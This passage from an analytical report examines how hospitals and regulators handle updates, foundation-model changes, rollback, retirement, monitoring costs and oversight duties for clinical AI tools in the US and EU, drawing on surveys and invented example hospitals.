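*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The effort involved may be one reason. *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that legal experts warned companies not to underestimate it. The researchers call the low figure a missed opportunity and suspect there are other, unidentified barriers. Some developers may not have planned any significant changes.

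About 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the developer would notify users. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the label or instructions and only 30% used direct correspondence. A hospital that does not reread the instructions could easily miss an update, which is another reason for the contract to require direct notice.

### European rules on modification

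Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a significant change can require a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a product meets legal requirements. The AI Act will require one after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

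| | American plan | EU device law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs fresh review | A significant change that is outside the plan or departs from its method | A significant change | A substantial modification |
| Changes defined in advance | The FDA authorises them with the device | No formal mechanism yet; the Commission proposed one in December 2025 | Exempt if the developer documented them in the original assessment |
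| Detail required | Guidance with worked examples | Largely a matter for the notified body and the developer's quality system | Not specified |
| Applies to medical devices | Now | Now | From August 2028 |

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the two European concepts do not correspond, and that the official guidance on significant changes covers only older certificates during the transition to the current regulation. Retraining could therefore be exempt under one law and need review under the other. The Commission may limit AI Act requirements where device law gives equivalent protection, but it has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details.

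Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost of reassessment often leads developers to sell models that never change. One of them works for Philips, a medical device maker. They welcome the proposal to bring change control plans into device law but object that such plans cover only changes a developer can foresee. That limit also makes a plan safe, because a regulator cannot judge a change that nobody has described. Their more practical suggestion is that European authorities define the evidence and monitoring needed for software changes outside a plan, so that developers know what to prepare when they have to correct an unexpected fault.

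Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought will take on the developer's duties. Setting an alert threshold within the range the developer allows would not normally count as a substantial modification, but retraining the model for a different group of patients could.

### When another company changes the model

Change control plans work best when the developer controls the change. Many generative tools, however, rely on a foundation model that another company may update or withdraw for reasons unrelated to health care. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that developers may struggle to specify such changes in advance. Hyperscribe's scores rose when its underlying models changed, but another tool's scores could fall.

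The device maker can pin the model's version, which means requesting a particular release instead of the newest one. Innolitics advises negotiating pinning and notice of changes with the model's supplier. But a pinned version is available only as long as the supplier offers it, and pinning can delay a useful correction.

Rerunning a fixed set of test cases can show whether a supplier has changed a model without notice, and Innolitics has proposed doing this every night. However, a fixed set can miss faults that affect only rare types of note. If an update makes the model worse at handling a type that accounts for 1 in 500 notes, the chance that a random set of 200 contains none of that type is (499 ÷ 500)²⁰⁰, or about two in three. If the set contains none, rerunning it every night would never reveal the fault.

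When a supplier withdraws a model, the notice period needs to be long enough for both the device maker and the hospital to test the replacement. Suppose the supplier gives 60 days' notice, and the device maker needs 40 days to adapt its product to the replacement and test it. The hospital then has 20 days for its own checks. If the change needs a new 510(k), 60 days is far too short, since the FDA's target for a decision is 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the developer's answers. Hall Render recommends contingency planning, which could include keeping a second supplier's model tested and ready.

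#### A confidential file for foundation models

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether suppliers should be able to give the agency confidential information about their models in a "foundation model device master file". Hall Render lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups, and commitments about updates. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application without seeing it. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

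The FDA already has a similar arrangement for drugs. In Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc gives the example of a company that makes gel capsules and wants to keep its ingredients secret, although the FDA needs to know them when it assesses a drug in that capsule. One file could also serve many devices built on the same model, which would save repeated work. If the model had a fault, the FDA could look up which applications had referred to the file.

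The main objection is that suppliers may not file anything. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA mentions suppliers' "limited incentive to disclose". Confidentiality is also a problem, because a device maker cannot design around a weakness it is not allowed to read about, and hospitals would learn nothing from the file. The comparison with capsules is weaker for products that change often, since each new version of a model could make its file out of date.

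The file would be most useful if suppliers had to promise notice of updates before using it, because the notices would keep protecting patients after the device goes on sale. Device makers with enough bargaining power can already get the same promise by contract.

### The hospital's side of an update

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate these devices, and they have a strong case on technical testing. But a developer usually cannot tell how an update will work with a particular hospital's laboratory, patients and alert threshold.

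#### Change log and local validation

The hospital needs a change log for each system. Each entry should give the date, the old and new versions (including those of any foundation model), the developer's description of the change, the test results and the name of the person who approved the release. The hospital should also log its own changes, such as a new laboratory analyser, because staff investigating a fall in performance need to see everything that changed at the time.

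The record of each result should show which model produced it, because the software's version number may not identify the model. In the Fibresolve study, the software was version 2, but about one patient in ten had no lung capacity reading and so got a result from the older model.

Repeating every local test after every update would take too long. An example rule could match the checks to the change:

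| Change | Local check before full release |
|---|---|
| Security fix or new screen layout | Confirm the version and rerun a small set of saved cases |
| Retrained model with the same inputs | Run both versions on the same past patients, compare groups and reset the threshold |
| New inputs or a new foundation model | The same comparison, followed by a silent trial |
| New function, users or patients | Treat it as a new system and send it to the committee |

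The developer's description should not decide the category by itself, as the supposed formatting change in the allergy example showed.

Comparing two versions takes less work than testing a new system, because doctors can concentrate on the patients on whom the versions disagree. If the old and new sepsis alerts disagree on 5% of the invented hospital's roughly 1,670 monthly admissions, doctors have about 83 charts to review. The review shows which version is right more often, but not how many cases both miss, so the hospital still needs its regular check of sensitivity. It also has to reset the alert threshold, because a retrained model may give the same patient a different score.

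#### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, only some users get the new version at first. The faulty version in the allergy example drafted every note for nine days and left out 108 allergies. If it had drafted one note in ten, it would have left out about 11. The fault would still have been detectable, since those drafts would have contained about 7 new allergies instead of the expected 18. But someone has to count the allergies to notice the shortfall, and faults take longer to detect in a smaller group. Choosing the first users at random also gives a fairer comparison than asking for volunteers, who may check the output more carefully than their colleagues. Some vendors update all their customers at once, so a hospital that wants a staged release should have it written into the contract.

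Rollback means returning to the previous version. In its guidance, the FDA prompts developers to consider whether they need criteria and a plan for it. Rollback works only if the old version still runs with its old settings and data connections. If another company has withdrawn the underlying model, rollback may be impossible. Hospitals should therefore test the rollback before a release and agree with the vendor how long it will keep the old version available. If rollback is impossible, staff need the same manual fallback they would use in any other failure.

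### Retirement

A hospital may retire a system because it performs badly, costs too much, has a better replacement or is no longer needed, as with Wisconsin's model for predicting busy days in the emergency department. Sometimes the hospital has no choice because the vendor goes out of business or discontinues the product. When it does have a choice, it should compare the system with whatever will follow it, since a mediocre alert may be worth keeping for another few months if the alternative is no alert.

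#### Replacement care

When a system is retired, somebody has to take over each task it performed, including tasks that nobody wrote down. For example, a clinic may book patients from the system's list, or another program may use its score. Before the end date, the system's owner should find out which people and programs receive its output, and arrange care for patients it has flagged but nobody has seen. The owner should also remove the score from protocols and its field from screens, because staff could mistake an empty field for low risk.

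#### Records

Patients may ask about a system's output long after the hospital has stopped using the system. The AI Act requires hospitals to keep logs for at least six months, but patients in England generally have three years from learning of an injury to bring a claim. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to show whether an alert fired.

A hospital would be safer keeping the system's outputs, version history, settings and test results for as long as it keeps the related patient records. It should export them before the contract ends, in a format it can read without the vendor's software. The hospital usually cannot keep the model itself, so it may be unable to rerun a disputed case. Stored inputs and outputs may then be the only evidence of what happened.

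#### Staff who rely on the tool

The hypothetical sepsis alert shows how much the effect of retiring a system can depend on staff habits. Under the assumptions in its monitoring plan, staff recognised 70% of cases in time before the alert was introduced, and staff and alert together now recognise 82% in time. Retiring the alert would lead to 120 more cases being recognised late each year if staff still recognise 70% on their own, but 320 more if they now recognise only half.

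The hospital can measure this before the end date by hiding the alert on one ward at a time while the software continues to run. A nurse elsewhere watches the scores and phones the ward if a flagged patient has had no assessment within an agreed time. If the nurse often has to phone, the ward needs training or more frequent observations before the hospital switches the software off. The test takes several weeks, so the contract should also set how much notice the vendor must give before withdrawing the product.

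## How far hospitals carry this out, and who should bear the cost

Much of the work that governance frameworks call for, such as hiding an alert on one ward at a time before retiring it, takes weeks of staff time. Surveys show that most American hospitals with predictive AI do some of this work, though often for only some of their tools. Independent hospitals do far less of it than hospitals that belong to health systems.

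### What American hospitals report

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. Of 2,425 hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their patient-record software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that built their own models, belonged to a health system or had high operating margins were more likely to test.

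*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing became more common between 2023 and 2024. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share that tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. In 2024, 58% also monitored all or most of their models after go-live. The figure is 79% if hospitals that monitored only some or a few models are included, so both numbers appear in accounts of the survey.

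| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested all or most models for accuracy | For bias | Monitored all or most after go-live |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a health system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

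Belonging to a system makes a much bigger difference than size. System members also account for the progress. The share of them testing accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, while the share of independent hospitals doing so went from 44% to 41%. The sample probably included fewer than 200 independent hospitals that used predictive AI, so the small fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign that they are catching up.

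Actual practice may be worse than these figures suggest. Hospitals assessed themselves, and only about half of those invited took part. They could also count tests on data from the "hospital or health system", so a small hospital can report a local evaluation that used mainly the patients of a larger one in the same system. Of the hospitals using models, 18% did not know whether anyone monitored them, although the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's IT.

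Generative AI has spread since then. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used it in 2025. Counting only tools integrated with the patient record, use nearly doubled in a year, from 32% in 2024 (*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*) to 61% in 2025.

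Richwine and colleagues do not report how many hospitals tested these tools. They found that critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, after allowing for other differences, but they found no significant gap for generative AI. Critical access hospitals, which have the least capacity for testing, are therefore adopting generative AI, which is the hardest kind to test.

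In its 2026 survey questionnaire, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks hospitals separate questions about evaluating predictive and generative tools. It also asks what share of their tools they have information about, covering development, testing and intended use. Most of the answers should predate the end of the federal model card requirement on 28 December, so researchers could use them as a baseline for measuring how much of this information hospitals lose.

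Evidence from England is mostly about obstacles. A 2025 study by Ramsay and colleagues, included in El Arab and colleagues' review of clinical AI after development, found that early NHS projects struggled with staffing, contracts, project management and connecting IT systems. These problems resemble the American ones, but the findings do not show what share of NHS hospitals test or monitor their tools.

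### What the 2026 reviews found

Although 79% of American hospitals with predictive AI monitor at least some of it, El Arab and colleagues found few studies that describe monitoring in routine care. They screened 628 records and included 18 studies, most of which cover other topics, such as silent trials, methods for handling drift, and how hospitals organise the work.

The review excluded reports published outside academic journals, so it must miss some of what hospitals do. But many survey respondents may use "monitoring" to mean something modest, such as checking that a score still appears on the screen.

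Nobody has yet shown that governance improves patients' health. El Arab and colleagues note that trials of AI tools are multiplying, while trials of monitoring systems, response procedures and governance arrangements are "largely absent". With its weekly counts, the Mayo Clinic did find algorithms that had stopped running, which makes a benefit plausible. But there is no estimate of how much harm such checks prevent and at what cost. A small hospital choosing between paying someone to monitor software and hiring another nurse needs that estimate.

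*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies and the American rules. It lists unequal capacity among hospitals as one of four main gaps, along with weak monitoring after sale, weak protection against bias and unclear accountability. It proposes a framework that hospitals can scale to their resources. The studies were too varied to combine statistically, so the review is better evidence that the gaps exist than that the framework would close them.

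For generative tools, even the benefits are hard to add up. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reviewed 17 studies of administrative and documentation tools. Staff's perceived workload, the time recorded in software logs, safety and later outcomes did not consistently improve together. Tools whose output was good on average could still make serious errors and require a lot of checking. A hospital that counts the time saved on typing should subtract the time clinicians spend verifying the text.

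### What the work costs

Hospitals rarely publish what governance costs them per AI system, but surveys give some idea of how much they budget for it. Advisory Board (2025) describes a Black Book Research survey of 182 hospital leaders. The median hospital had allocated 4.2% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget to AI governance and safety. Large health systems allocated 6.8% and small hospitals 2.3%. Seven in ten respondents had seen at least one AI pilot fail because of weak measures of success, poor fit with staff's work or gaps in data.

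More hospitals now have formal governance than have the resources for it. In a 2025 survey of finance chiefs, 70% had some AI governance process, up from 41% a year earlier, but only half had enough resources to implement AI tools (Fierce Healthcare, *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*). The survey covered 233 health systems (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*). In another survey, 93% of health systems used AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it (Pennic, 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*).

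The table estimates the hours from the tasks, using the invented hospital with 20,000 admissions and 1,000 sepsis cases a year. It assumes that reviewing a patient's chart takes ten minutes and checking a drafted note takes five.

| Work (invented figures) | Clinician hours per year |
|---|---|
| Confirm 1,000 sepsis cases to measure the alert's sensitivity | 167 |
| Compare two new versions of the alert, 83 disputed charts each | 28 |
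| Check 300 notes from a drafting tool, four times | 100 |

These two tools need almost 300 hours. They are among the more demanding ones, but Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with AI use it for an average of about nine purposes. If each takes 100 hours, the total is 900 hours, or about half a full-time post. At $100 an hour, that costs $90,000 a year before the hospital pays any data scientists, IT staff or lawyers. Writing new test cases would cost more. Clinicians spent 919 hours on Hyperscribe's rubrics, for example.

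Some costs hardly change with the number of tools, because a hospital needs one committee, one policy, one inventory and one channel for reporting incidents whether it has two tools or twenty. But each additional tool needs its own intake review, contract, local test, staff training, monitoring and checks after updates. Each one also lengthens the queue. At Stanford's 2024 pace of four tools a year, nine tools would take more than two years.

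Small hospitals pay more per note for the same assurance. At the same error rate, a 25-hour review of 300 random notes is about as likely to find a serious error whether a hospital drafts 1,000 notes a month or 10,000, so the smaller hospital pays ten times as much per note drafted. Suppose its IT quality and safety budget is $500,000. The typical 2.3% share is $11,500, or 115 hours at $100 an hour, which barely covers the drafting tool.

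### Who should do the work

Patients, providers and device companies commented on the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*), and RAPS describes their advice as competing. The American Hospital Association sent the FDA its recommendations on 19 October (AHA News, 2026, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*).

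Vaidya reported that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. They have a good case, because hospitals would otherwise duplicate much of the work. Comparing two versions of the hypothetical sepsis alert takes about 14 hours of chart review. If each of the 731 hospitals using Epic's second sepsis model did the same after an update, they would spend about 10,000 hours in total. A developer could answer many of the same questions once, on a larger and more varied sample, and send every hospital the results.

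But some of those hours would not be duplicated effort, because each hospital still has to set its own alert threshold. The developer should therefore pay for tests whose results apply at every hospital, such as whether an update has made a drafting tool omit allergies, and each hospital should pay for checks that depend on local conditions.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, foundation model suppliers and health systems, wants requirements to rise gradually with risk. It supports the FDA's two-axis risk rating as a way to decide what evidence and safeguards a device needs, but not as a new system of legal classes. The Chamber warns that if small differences in rating led to large differences in obligations, companies would design products around the category boundaries instead of the real risks. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples,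 because two companies could otherwise rate similar devices differently.

The request for criteria is reasonable because the FDA's line between informing and directing a user is vague. But a gradual scale is harder to enforce than a clear boundary, since developers and reviewers can argue about every point on it. Lighter requirements before sale also leave questions unanswered, and a hospital then has to answer them itself or use the device without knowing the answers.

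The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to general claims that a device is "competent". It also asks the FDA for examples of when a silent trial would produce reliable enough evidence. Silent trials are a good source of evidence, but they run inside hospitals, whose staff have to connect the data and confirm the outcomes. If the FDA relies on them more, developers should pay the hospitals that host them.

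The Chamber wants the FDA to work closely with industry and standards bodies on writing the evaluation standards. Companies have valuable knowledge of how their products fail, but they would also be helping to set the tests their own products must pass, so hospitals and patients should have a say in what counts as passing.

Another dispute concerns tools that patients use directly. The Chamber argues that the FDA should not presume they are riskier. In its view, risk depends on how an output leads to action and whether a qualified person reviews it first. It adds that telling people to seek care they don't need also causes harm. The argument works for a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment, but it is much weaker for one that advises on chest pain at night, when nobody else will review the answer.

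Patients have reason to care more about whether the work is done than about who does it. *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) describes unease about AI in rural areas, where hospitals are least able to test it. A missed case of sepsis is as dangerous in a 20-bed hospital as in a large one, which is a good argument for giving every hospital the same minimum duty. But a small hospital might meet that duty only on paper, or give up a tool that was helping its patients.

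Researchers tend to favour public support for hospitals. Nong and colleagues recommend technical help, education and tools for checking whether models are fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. In a research brief from the University of Minnesota, Nong argues that well-funded hospitals can design and evaluate models for their own patients, while poorer ones buy products that may not suit their patients. But support alone will not lead a hospital to test its models if its managers see no reason to, so it needs to come with some duty to test.

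### A separate law for academic medical centres

In an opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, Scott Gottlieb proposed a separate legal framework for models built in academic medical centres. Three experts told RAPS that they support the plan.

There is a good case for regulating models that hospitals build for their own use differently from commercial ones. A company sells the same product to hospitals it may never visit, so a regulator examines the product before sale. An academic centre that builds a sepsis model for its own wards has the patients' records, can see the results and can change the model quickly. A full device application could also cost more than the model is worth to one hospital.

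The main objection is that the people who build the model may also approve it and judge its results. Congress could address this by requiring registration, incident reports and periodic outside audits, and by providing a power to suspend models that fail. These duties would be less burdensome than a device application and would apply while the hospital is using the model, when most of the useful evidence appears.

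Deciding which hospitals should qualify is harder. Richwine and colleagues reported that 55% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2025 had at least one self-developed model. That is far more hospitals than there are academic centres, though the researchers think many of these "self-developed" tools are modified commercial models. A law limited to academic centres would change nothing for the other hospitals.

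A centre may also share its model with a community hospital that has different patients and no data scientists. The argument for lighter rules then fails, because the builder cannot easily see how the model performs there. The lighter rules should stop applying when a model leaves the organisation that built it, or the builder should have to monitor it at the new site.

### Help for small hospitals

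#### Shared monitoring

Several hospitals could jointly pay one team to monitor the products they all use. If ten hospitals with 4,000 admissions a year each pooled their data, the margin of error on the hypothetical alert's quarterly sensitivity would narrow from 11 percentage points to 3.5. The hospitals could also share a data scientist whom none of them could afford alone.

However, pooling results can hide a failure at one hospital. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 40% at one of the ten hospitals, the combined figure would fall only to 76%, still above the 75% threshold for a review. Each hospital therefore has to run its own daily checks on missing scores and software versions, and the shared team should report results for each site even when they are imprecise.

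ECRI's reporting network is already a shared service for incidents, and *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) also reports that ECRI has extended it to AI. But the network depends on somebody noticing the error, so it complements shared monitoring and cannot replace it.

#### Regional networks

The survey results for system members suggest that sharing staff and procedures helps, although these hospitals are also richer on average. An independent hospital could get some of the same benefit by joining a network led by a larger centre. Richwine and colleagues point to the Health AI Partnership, which runs a network of health care sites, as one source of help. The larger centre could lend reviewers and templates, but smaller hospitals should make their own final decisions, because the centre's staff will not be there when a laboratory is slow or a night shift is short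 of nurses.

#### Duties on vendors

Companies that make medical-record software are well placed to reduce the work. Regulators or buyers could require the software to include a standard report that counts missing scores, identifies the version in use and selects a random sample of charts for review. Hospital staff would still have to read the charts, but they would not need a programmer to find them.

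A hospital's choice of vendor may already affect how much it tests its models. Chang and colleagues found that, among hospitals using AI, 80% of those with the market-leading record system tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of those with other systems. Some of that gap must reflect differences in the hospitals' size and wealth. Vendors would pass on the cost of new duties in their prices, but they would spread it over hundreds of hospitals. Because a vendor has an interest in favourable results, each hospital or its shared team should recalculate a few figures independently.

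#### Payment

Zionts and Tahir report that the $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program will bring many new AI tools to rural areas, despite little evidence that they improve access or health there. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the programme could also build rural hospitals' capacity to use AI. Whether it does depends on what the grants cover, because a grant that pays only for software gives a rural hospital another product to test without the staff to test it.

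States could require each grant for a clinical AI system to include money for local validation and several years of monitoring, either at the hospital or through a shared service. The same money would then fund fewer tools. States could also randomly stagger when monitoring starts, to test whether it prevents harm to patients.
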